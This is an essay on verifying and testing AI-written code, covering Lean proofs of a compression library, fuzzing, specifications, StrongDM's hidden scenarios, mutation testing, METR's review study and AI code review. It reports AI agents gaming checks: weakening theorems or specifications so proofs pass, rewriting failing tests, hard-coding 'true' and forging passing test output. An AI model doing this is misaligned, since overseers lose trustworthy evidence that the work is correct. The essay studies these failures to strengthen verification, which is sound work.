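Here "ok d" means that decompression finished without reporting an error and returned exactly d. The limit of 2³⁰ bytes is one gibibyte, or a little over a billion bytes. Tests could never cover every input within this limit, since there are 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

Nobody asked for the size limit. Claude's proof used "fuel", a counter that decreases as a program runs, so that Lean could confirm that the program must stop. Limiting the input size guaranteed enough fuel. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In a later version of the theorem, shown in slides from Lean, the caller can choose any maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

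### A compressor that doesn't compress

The theorem would hold even for a program that compresses nothing. If compress(d, ℓ) = d and decompress(x) = ok x, both functions just copy their input, so decompressing a "compressed" file returns the original, and the proof takes one line.

No lossless compressor can make every input smaller, so that can't be the requirement. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least two inputs would share an output, and the decompressor couldn't tell which one to return. A compressor can meet the weaker requirement that the output never exceed the input by more than a few bytes, but so can the copier. People want the files they actually have to get much smaller. The DEFLATE standard, RFC Editor's *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (1996), claims "efficiency comparable to the best" methods of its day, a claim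 about typical files and rival programs. Measurement can support such a claim, but it is hard to see what theorem would express it.

The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. If Claude had misread the standard in the same way in both halves of the program, the round trip would still work, but files from other programs would fail to open. This is a realistic worry because Senjak and Hofmann found several unclear points in the standard. They too could show compatibility with other programs only by testing it. The evidence for lean-zip's compatibility is that it passes the C library's test suite. De Moura describes passing those tests as "confirming behavioral equivalence", which is too strong because tests cover only the inputs somebody chose.

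Claude also proved matching round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, a common file format that wraps it. Other proofs cover Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum that detects accidental damage. These rule out mistakes in parts that a program that only copies its input wouldn't have. However, none of the round-trip theorems implies that any file gets smaller.

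### Fuzzing the verified program

Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was supposed to be correct and give up early.

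The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 executions it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

One bug was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and finds the compressed data inside them. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser passed that number on without checking it against the real size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

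The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, computing the sum modulo 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. Attackers exploit this kind of error. A 156-byte ZIP file could also trigger this bug. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

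Both bugs involved the same unchecked number in the ZIP file. A proof that the parser never requests more data than the file contains would have prevented that number from triggering either bug, but the runtime would still have been faulty for other programs.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks. Most of the fuzzing looked for memory errors, and Lean prevents most of those in any program, with or without proofs. Claude credited Lean's type system when it assessed the code. The older compiler study that Gopinathan cites is a better comparison for the proofs themselves, because random testing found no bugs in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler but did find some in an unverified part.

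### Where the proof stops

As de Moura told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, the kernel is almost all one has to trust for a mathematical theorem. A program also has to run, so its trusted base also includes the compiler, the runtime, the operating system, the hardware and any unproved code in the same package.

| Part or property | Covered by lean-zip's proofs? | Other evidence |
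|---|---|---|
| Round trip through compression and decompression | Yes, up to the size limit | Tests |
| Smaller files | No | Measurement |
| Files made by other programs | Not by the round-trip theorems | The C library's tests |
| Archive parser | No | Fuzzing, which found a crash |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | No | Fuzzing, which found a memory error |
| Operating system and hardware | No | Ordinary use |

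Several commenters on Hacker News objected to Gopinathan's title. They argued that Lean had proved one part of the program correct and that the bugs were in other parts. Fixing the runtime and the parser would leave every theorem about compression unchanged. One commenter compared the title to saying that a test suite was wrong because someone found a bug in a file it never tested. Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program, and that someone whose money is stolen through a buffer overflow won't be consoled to learn that the fault was in the language runtime.

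The objection is right about the proof, because "verified program had bugs" suggests that Lean accepted something false, and it didn't. (Lean's kernel has had a bug that allowed this, but that isn't what happened here.) However, Lean's slides say that the AI "proved the code correct" without mentioning the parser, so a reader could easily think the theorems cover more than they do. Anyone buying verified software would do well to ask for a list of what the theorems cover and what they leave out.

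### Who writes the specification

When an AI writes both the code and the proof, people's main remaining job is the specification. In Pant's words, "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof." A person can write the specification in Lean or describe the requirement in English for an AI to formalize. Somebody then has to check the formal version, by reading it or trying it on examples, before relying on the proof.

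De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. An AI writes the fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This works well for tasks like sorting, where the slow program is short. It helps less when nobody has a simple version to start from.

The division of work between people and machines was less clear in lean-zip, where Claude introduced the size limit itself. That limit was harmless and easy to see, but an AI trying to get a proof accepted can succeed either by finding the proof or by making the theorem easier. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes a case in which an AI completing a proof about data compression used a weaker definition than the researchers intended. Lean accepted the proof, and the researchers caught the change only because they read the statement.

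De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs, but that is true only once the specification is fixed. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write specifications for short programs in a language whose operators had swapped meanings, such as a minus sign for addition. In 31 of 124 attempts without special guidance, the agents' specifications excluded inputs that the task required. Some covered only inputs for which the program's loop never ran, which makes the proof easy. Guidance reduced the 31 to 26. The researchers caught these cases by checking that each specification covered certain inputs, and somebody has to design that check separately from the proof.

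As with theorems in mathematics, a specification that is too strict is easier to catch than one that is too loose. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### An audit with planted defects

If people can't read every specification either, another AI could check whether each one matches the request. Zhai and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They prepared two packages for each of 12 small Python tasks, one sound and one with a planted defect. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof, and all 24 passed the proof checker.

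There were three defects of each of four kinds:

- a weak postcondition, meaning a condition on the result that wrong results can also meet
- a mismatch between the source code and the program in the proof
- incorrect rules for how the programming language behaves
- a shortcut that assumes part of the result without justification

GPT-5.6 Sol audited each package without knowing which ones were defective. It identified 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. The audits for the other two defects produced no report at first because the provider had run out of capacity, but the model found both on a second attempt. In one package, the model noticed a planted rule that skipped over an incorrect program and supplied the right answer.

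Twelve defects are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even 12 detections out of 12 give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 100%, and counting the two missing reports as failures gives 55% to 95%. The defects were artificial, the researchers chose tasks that were easy to inspect, and only one expert, an author of the paper, confirmed the labels. Defects that arise when an AI attempts a hard proof may look quite different. In one natural example from the same project, a proof about splitting text into words used a definition of a space that included only four of Python's 29 whitespace characters. An AI audit flagged this as a concern, but the package still counted as a success under the project's original scoring rule.

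### Kleppmann's prediction

Formal verification, or proving that a program meets its specification, has been rare because for most software it costs more than the bugs it would prevent. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day for each line of code.

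In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification mainstream. He argued that AI would make proofs much cheaper, and that people would need proofs so that they could stop reading AI-written code. He also argued that AI could write proofs despite being unreliable, because a strict checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again. He expected writing specifications to become the difficult part, and thought that culture would soon limit adoption more than technology.

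The first part has held up well. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave AI agents 159 Rust programs with specifications written by people and asked for proofs in Lean. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly before Kleppmann's post, proved 3.8% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%, including 89.2% of the smaller programs and 50.0% of the larger ones. The next best model, GPT-6 Sol, proved 18.9%, so this ability isn't yet common to all leading models. Li and Wang also often replaced ordinary computer arithmetic with exact mathematical numbers, so a proof could succeed for a program that fails in practice because of rounding or overflow.

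Success rates vary greatly with how much help the agent gets. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that the same Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the tasks in another benchmark, at an average cost of $13.65 each. Those tasks come from Rust projects that people had already verified, and agents do worse and cost more when the surrounding proofs are withheld. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proved all 100 theorems in a sample from existing Lean projects for $135 in total, but only 89 of those proofs met a stricter rule about which axioms they could use.

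Whole projects are harder. Ye and colleagues gave agents 43 software projects with fixed specifications and asked them to write all the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent finished 27, and ten projects were not finished by any agent. Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. This is fine unless the complicated algorithm was chosen for speed and the specification didn't require speed.

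The 43 projects have 2,705 specifications, or about 63 each. Proofs cost $1.35 to $13.65 each in the two studies that give prices, so a typical project would cost about $85 to $860. This is only a rough estimate, since hard proofs cost more and some can't yet be produced at any price. It also leaves out the human work of writing and checking 63 specifications, which could easily cost more than the proofs.

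Verifying existing C code still seems laborious. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of another compression library. The main decoder function alone took 1,595 agent sessions, and people approved every change to the specifications. The work also exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the C code.

### Verified code in industry

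Several large companies use proofs in products, though often alongside tests. Cedar, AWS's language for rules about who may access what, has a model written in Lean. AWS has proved, for example, that the model denies a request whenever any "forbid" rule applies, whatever the "permit" rules allow. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. AWS compares the two on about 100 million random inputs every night and won't release a version until the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date. As Pant points out, these comparisons don't prove that the Rust program always agrees with the model.

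Other projects prove properties of the code that runs. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust and translating the code into Lean to verify it as the engineers wrote it. An AWS privacy service uses verified code to add random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal information about individuals. AWS is building a verified compiler for its Trainium AI chips. The project has about 200,000 lines of Lean so far, but a proof covering the whole path from source code to chip is still a long-term goal. These examples come from slides by de Moura, who created Lean and works at AWS, so they are probably among the best available.

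They are also unusual kinds of software, because cryptography, access control and compilers have fairly clear specifications and mistakes in them are very expensive. Kleppmann's prediction about cost is well on its way to coming true, but there is little sign yet that verification has spread to ordinary business software. Cheaper proofs may not be enough. Kleppmann notes that users bear much of the cost of bugs, and developers who don't bear that cost have little reason to pay for proofs, even cheap ones.

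### Properties that resist specification

Some properties are hard to specify because they depend on the world outside the program. Good compression depends on which files people have, and speed depends on the machine. Other properties need a more detailed model of the computer. De Moura gives the example of a cryptographic library that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which can reveal the key to an attacker. A theorem about the library's outputs wouldn't rule this out, because the outputs are all correct. Running time can be proved independent of the key, but only with a model that includes branches and memory access.

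It is also hard to list everything a program should not do. A commenter on Hacker News gave the example of a program that prints "Hello, world!". A buyer who receives it from a contractor or an AI wants to know that it prints those words and doesn't steal passwords, install anything or lock a file that other programs need. One can prove each of these properties once somebody has thought of it. A restricted environment that blocks access to files and the network may be more practical, since it doesn't require a complete list.

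People may disagree about what a program should do. De Moura mentions medical devices and voting systems, whose specifications involve values as well as logic. A formal specification at least makes the choice public, so people can argue about it before the software is in use. For much everyday software, though, the only description of correct behaviour is a few paragraphs of English and users' reactions.

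## StrongDM: tests in place of reading code

StrongDM sells software that controls which people and programs can reach a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, set up a three-person AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) calls the result a software factory, in which people describe what the software should do and AI agents write the code, test it and revise it until it passes.

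The team doesn't prove anything about this code, so it doesn't need a formal specification, and the method can work on ordinary business software, where people have mostly not used proofs. Unlike lean-zip's theorem, though, a test covers only the case it tries. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of an AI model, which people also judge by how they behave instead of reading them.

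### Scenarios the agents can't see

At first the agents worked without tests and didn't get far. With tests they got further, but they took shortcuts. A function that always returns `true` passes any test that expects only `true`. The tests were also in the same codebase as the program, so an agent could rewrite a failing test to match its code.

McCarthy's team replaced these tests with scenarios, which are end-to-end stories about a user. For example, a new employee asks for access to a shared folder, a manager approves, and the employee can then open it. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, and an AI model judges whether each run turned out well.

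StrongDM's *The Principles* calls the starting point a seed, which can be a full written specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. The agents write code, the scenarios run, and the results go back to the agents. This repeats until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), Chauhan describes a version of the process for bug reports. An agent first has to reproduce the bug. If it can't, it stops and reports what it tried. Otherwise, it edits the code and repeats the reproduction after every edit until the bug is gone. The finished change comes with the failing run from before and the passing run from after. Chauhan thinks agents must be allowed to stop without changing anything, because otherwise they may invent a bug and fix it. He also warns that agents will forge passing test output, so the check has to run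 outside their control.

### Replicas of Okta and Slack

The team's software manages permissions across other companies' services, and testing against the real services is slow and sometimes risky. These services limit how many requests a customer can send, and many test agents working at once can look like an attack. So the team had agents build replicas of Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas, including failures it wouldn't want to cause in a live service.

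Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that imitates it. Taylor's main idea was to aim for full compatibility with the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to communicate with it. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team then compares each replica with the live service until it finds no more differences.

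The replicas are part of the trusted base. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *Software factories and the agentic moment* objected that errors in a replica will carry over into the test results. Suppose the real Okta took a minute to register that someone had left the company, while the replica did so at once. Every scenario about departing employees could pass while the product left their access open for a minute. Comparing the replica with the live service reduces this risk, but only for behaviour somebody thought to compare. Services also change, and Chauhan lists replicas drifting from the real service among the ways a factory can fail.

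### Satisfaction and its sampling error

Much of the team's software contains AI models and behaves differently from run to run, so a single pass or fail isn't very informative. The team instead measures what it calls satisfaction, the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably satisfy the user.

Suppose there are 20 scenarios, the team runs each one 50 times, and the AI judge accepts 940 of the 1,000 runs. Satisfaction is 94%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be

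√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0075,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92.5% to 95.5%.

This interval is too narrow, because 50 runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The 60 failures could come from one scenario that failed all 50 times and ten scattered failures elsewhere. The product would then score 94% with one feature completely broken. An estimate of how the product does on tasks outside the set should treat the 20 scenarios as the sample, which in this example widens the margin of error from 1.5 points to roughly ten. Narrowing that margin would take more scenarios, because running the same ones 500 times each would barely change it.

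The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every good run and a third of the bad ones. Then 910 good runs and 90 bad ones would produce the same 940 acceptances, and the true figure would be 91%. More runs would not remove this error, so somebody has to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Even if all 1,000 runs succeeded and were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that handles a million access requests would get about 3,000 of them wrong. Attackers also search for the cases that fail, so they don't behave like a sample of typical users.

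The agents also keep working until the scenarios pass, which gives flawed versions repeated chances to pass by luck. If each flawed version has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring scenarios to keep passing guards against luck, but feedback from failed runs can also teach the agents what the hidden scenarios contain. Machine-learning researchers deal with the same problem by setting aside a final test set that they don't use while tuning a model. A factory could likewise keep some scenarios for a single use just before release.

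McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores or defect counts, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works at StrongDM.

### StrongDM since February 2026

StrongDM was already being sold when McCarthy described the factory in public. Delinea (2026), another access-management company, had announced on 15 January that it would buy StrongDM. The purchase closed on 5 March, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026), which doesn't mention the factory. On its *StrongDM* page, Delinea tells existing customers that nothing changes for them.

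The factory was still running in the autumn. The 28 September entry in StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a log of the models the team uses, assigns quality assurance to GPT-5.6 Sol and security review to Claude Opus 5.5. So the ban on review applies only to people.

StrongDM's *Factory* lists StrongDM ID, an identity system, among the AI team's products. In March Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced with Delinea that customers could use its keys with StrongDM ID to prove that a verified person had authorised an AI agent's action. The companies aimed the product partly at software factories. It can help assign responsibility, which is one of the jobs of review, but a person can authorise an action without understanding the code behind it.

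By May, Chauhan's advice to other companies was more cautious than the February rules. He prefers that routine changes go through automatically and risky ones wait for a person. He also wants every change to come with a plan, test evidence and a note of what remains uncertain, so that a reviewer can consider whether it does the right thing without reading every line. He doesn't say that StrongDM has dropped its ban.

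One security flaw in a StrongDM product became public in this period. Walker (2026), in *CVE-2026-4387*, explains that the company's desktop application saved a user's login credentials in an unencrypted file. Anyone who could copy the file could use it on another computer to act as that user. Walker's firm, SpecterOps, reported the flaw in May 2025, before the AI team existed, so it is not evidence against the factory. StrongDM fixed it in March 2026. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it as low severity in its own entry, *CVE-2026-4387* (2026).

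The flaw still shows what scenarios can miss. A user who logs in and reaches the right server is satisfied, wherever the application stores the credentials. A scenario would have caught the problem only if its author had thought of someone copying the file.

There seems to be no public record of a serious defect in code the factory wrote, but that isn't very reassuring because outsiders can inspect little of the code. The team released CXDB, a storage system with about 32,000 lines of code, but released its coding agent, Attractor, only as a written specification for others to give to their own agents. One commenter on Hacker News found a small bug in the factory's website, where pressing the right arrow key loaded the next article instead of the next screenshot. Another, a former customer, said they would never recommend StrongDM again because they consider unreviewed code unacceptable in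 a core security product.

### Why hidden tests are stronger

Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises leap years, and it mistakenly assumes that every fourth year is one. It writes `year % 4 == 0`, which checks that the year is divisible by 4, and its tests for 2023 and 2024 both pass. A hidden test for 1900 would fail, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

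The agent can't edit the hidden test, and it can't add a special case for 1900 because it doesn't know that year will be tested. The test also catches an honest misunderstanding if its author knew the right rule. But hiding the test doesn't by itself make it independent. If the same model wrote the scenarios from the same vague request, they might contain the same mistake.

One objection on Hacker News was that StrongDM has only moved the human effort, since people now curate scenarios the way they used to curate code. That seems largely right, but the method is still useful because someone can read 20 stories about users much faster than 32,000 lines of code, and people who can't program can read the stories too.

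*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) describes a different approach, which puts most of the effort into a detailed specification. An agent derives test cases from it in plain language before writing any code, then turns them into a script that runs without an AI model. This avoids the errors an AI judge can make when evaluating a run. But the agent has access to the test cases while it writes the code, so they lack the protection of hidden scenarios.

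### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. If no test fails for a given fault, the tests have a gap.

The correct rule for leap years is

`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

The table shows four faults that a tool might plant in it.

| Planted fault | Tests for 2023 and 2024 only | With 1900 and 2000 added |
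|---|---|---|
| Remove everything in brackets | Missed | Caught by 1900 |
| Remove `or year % 400 == 0` | Missed | Caught by 2000 |
| Change the first `==` to `!=` | Caught | Caught |
| Change `and` to `or` | Caught | Caught |

The first two tests catch two of the four faults, and the tests for the other two years catch the rest. Test coverage, a more common measure, is how much of the code runs during the tests. This program has one line, which every test runs, so its line coverage is 100% from the start.

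However, mutation testing can only alter code that exists. If the agent had left out the rule about centuries, no planted fault would have led anyone to test the year 1900. Mutation testing reveals weak tests for the program the agent wrote, which may not be the program somebody wanted. Some planted faults also don't change what the program does, so no test can catch them, and someone has to identify them.

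Minudel (2026), in *How I added mutation testing to my loop*, found that letting coding agents write tests after the code, and then checking those tests with mutation testing, gave results as good as writing the tests first, which many programmers prefer. Minudel also found that writing unit tests first used too much time and too many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for). This is one consultant's experience, and other teams may find otherwise.

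### Robert C. Martin's constraints

The best-known programmer to stop reading code is Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many others to write code for human readers. In a post of 23 July 2026, quoted in *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), Martin wrote that not reading his agents' code was the only way to benefit from their productivity. He relied instead on "extreme constraints", including unit tests, plain-language scenarios, quality metrics and mutation testing.

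Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin comparing this to not reading the binary code that a compiler produces. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a compiler translates a language with precise rules, so a programmer can know what the output should do. An agent starts from English and has to guess at whatever the instructions leave out. Martin did add that he trusts agents only "within limits".

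Within a month, on 19 August, Martin wrote that controlling the agents was hard work that used all his engineering skill, "even though I barely look at the code". Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, quotes that post and describes Martin's routine, in which he runs the application, one agent diagnoses problems, another fixes them, another audits the fixes, and another repairs what the audit finds. Seemann notes that by October Martin had "walked back" his use of a harness, the machinery around the agents that he used to constrain them, but this doesn't show that he went back to reading code.

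Seemann first reacted to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code is correct. But people who read code miss defects too, so he thinks the fair question is whether a process without readers lets fewer defects through. He doesn't claim that any process does yet. He also points out that a court could still hold the person who approved a release responsible (liability comes up later, with insurance).

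### Code that agents improve on their own

StrongDM's agents work towards goals that people set, whereas agents in a self-evolving codebase also look for work to do. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which an agent uses a product as a customer would, reports what breaks, fixes it, merges the fix and starts again. Over seven weeks, the system merged more than 1,094 changes to two products, one of them a toolkit for automated trading strategies in decentralised finance.

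One failure shows why such a system needs tests that use the software as a user would. An agent built a service for trying out trading strategies on past data, and all 38 of its unit tests passed. But when someone first started the service and sent it requests, it accepted every job, and each one failed immediately because the agent had never connected the data sources.

Roy's remedy is a "sealed test card". The agent that built a feature has to write exact steps for using it, the exact output to expect, and at least one bad input that the feature must reject. A fresh agent receives only the card. It runs on the weakest model available, because a stronger one might work out missing steps and hide a fault in the card. Afterwards, a program checks that the second agent hasn't changed any product files.

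The card would have caught the broken service, but it is a weaker safeguard than a hidden scenario because the builder writes it. An agent that misunderstands the request can build the wrong feature and write a card that the feature passes.

Other tests in the system are harder to pass with code that doesn't work. For a trade, the software carries out the transaction on a private copy of a blockchain and compares the account balances before and after. Code that only reports success fails because the balances haven't changed correctly.

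Roy reports no regressions (changes that broke something that used to work). He explains that this covers only regressions the system's own tests detected, so the code could have others. End-to-end tests are also poor at finding gradual decay inside the code. Roy cites an experiment by Shukla and colleagues in which security vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 6.2 per sample as AI models repeatedly revised code.

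Roy also applied the idea behind mutation testing to the second product, which publishes "signals" based on live data. The system mixed deliberately bad signals with real ones to see whether the quality checks would stop them. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of the signals that were true but out of date. Adding a panel of three AI models didn't reliably help. Fixed rules for recognising stale stories then raised the rate to 100%, where it stayed for over 40 rounds. That is a good argument for fixed rules where possible, but the 100% probably overstates how well the checks would catch new kinds of bad signal, because Roy's system got the rules from failures it had already seen.

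The loop cost about $0.38 per merged change, on subscriptions totalling around $350 a month. McCarthy suggests that a factory spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. The two systems do different work, so their costs aren't directly comparable, but producing code that nobody reads evidently doesn't have to cost as much as McCarthy's figure.

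### Changes that pass tests and fail review

These accounts come mostly from people describing their own methods. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a more direct comparison of tests with human review. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue description and the code but not the tests that grade its solution, so the tests are held out, as StrongDM's scenarios are.

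METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. It counted any change that failed the automated tests as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this 68% to allow for differences in reviewers' standards. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

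After the adjustment, the share of changes that passed the automated tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would merge. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points. Even allowing for the baseline, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Even a team that never reads its code should probably care about the last kind, because agents have to work with that code later. A commenter on Hacker News found that new features took many more tokens in messy code.

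METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write changes that maintainers would accept. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' normal automated checks, which made reviewing harder, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI changes.

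The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Code changes also improved within the study. On many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the automated tests, Claude Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. METR found weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was widening by about 10 points a year, but this largely disappeared when it looked only at the best model of each period.

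*From prompt rules to failing tests* provides newer, smaller-scale evidence. It was meant to show that agents forget written rules about how to structure code, but current models followed such rules well, though the same instructions had failed almost every time with the previous generation. When an agent did break a rule, its code still passed every functional test and it still wrote a tidy summary. Better models make these lapses rarer but don't make the tests any better at finding them. Systems trained to pass tests may also do so without achieving what the tests were meant to ensure.

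### Tests that reject correct work

Besides passing bad changes, as in METR's study, tests can fail good ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 benchmark problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

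The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

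OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of all 500 problems in the benchmark, and the audit didn't examine the others in the benchmark. That is still a high number, given that three experts had independently checked every problem for these faults when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024.

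A team that relies on tests alone would struggle to notice such faults. When a correct change fails a faulty test, the agents keep revising the change until it passes, and nobody reads the result. When a run fails, Chauhan advises looking for the fault in the process, including the scenario, before adjusting the instructions until that run passes.

The audit also found that the tests were no longer properly hidden. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original human fixes or problem descriptions in detail, because the projects are public and had entered the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI has stopped reporting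 scores on the benchmark.

StrongDM can avoid this by keeping its scenarios private, but then its customers can't examine them either and have to trust the company's claim that the scenarios are good.

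## AI agents as reviewers of AI-written code

A reviewer who reads code can notice a problem that no test covers, and AI agents can now do this kind of review. StrongDM's team, for example, forbids code review by people but not by AI.

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that most software teams should have an independent agent review what another agent wrote, with people stepping in only when the reviewing agent is unsure or the change is risky. He would keep people reviewing novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

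The paper, from June 2026, presents no new data. It rests on three claims: agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, people approve AI-written code without really checking it, and mandatory human review delays delivery.

### The evidence for the three claims

In Monperrus's view, code review serves to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of its own code. For defects, he cites SWE-bench, where the best agents went from resolving under 2% of issues to over 70% in about two years. But that benchmark measures fixing code rather than reviewing it, and METR found that maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass its tests. He also cites two more relevant papers, from 2022 and 2023, on automated review. They probably understate what current agents can do, but they can't show that current agents match human reviewers.

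The case for AI reviewers is weaker when it comes to sharing knowledge. An agent can explain every change in writing, but Monperrus cites no evidence that people would read these explanations or learn from them. He accepts that teams would need something like pair programming or mentoring to replace the informal conversations that review prompts. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) is enthusiastic about AI reviewers but would still keep people for accountability ("you cannot page a model at 3am") and for noticing requirements that nobody wrote down.

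Monperrus claims that people rubber-stamp AI-written code, but he cites only a 2015 paper about reviews at Microsoft, published long before agents wrote code. Newer evidence partly supports him. The 400 reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but their later approval rate was still only 37%.

The claim about bottlenecks is the best supported, although his source is a 2023 study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, gives more recent figures from Meta, where the amount of code per change rose by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey that Kerner describes, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

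AI reviewers may not remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review. Still, the strategies respondents found most useful were about people: giving review enough time and support, moving some of the work to earlier stages, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most.

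### How an AI review service works

GitHub's Copilot code review starts when a developer opens a pull request. An agent reads the change, looks up related code elsewhere in the project and reads any linked issues to learn what the change is for. For a long change, it first makes a plan. It then posts comments on particular lines, often with a suggested fix that the developer can apply with a click.

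Anthropic launched a slower and more expensive service, Code Review, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), several agents search for bugs in parallel, try to verify each one to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. The same money would buy 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so whether the agents are cheaper depends on the size of the change. Anthropic leaves the approval of changes to people.

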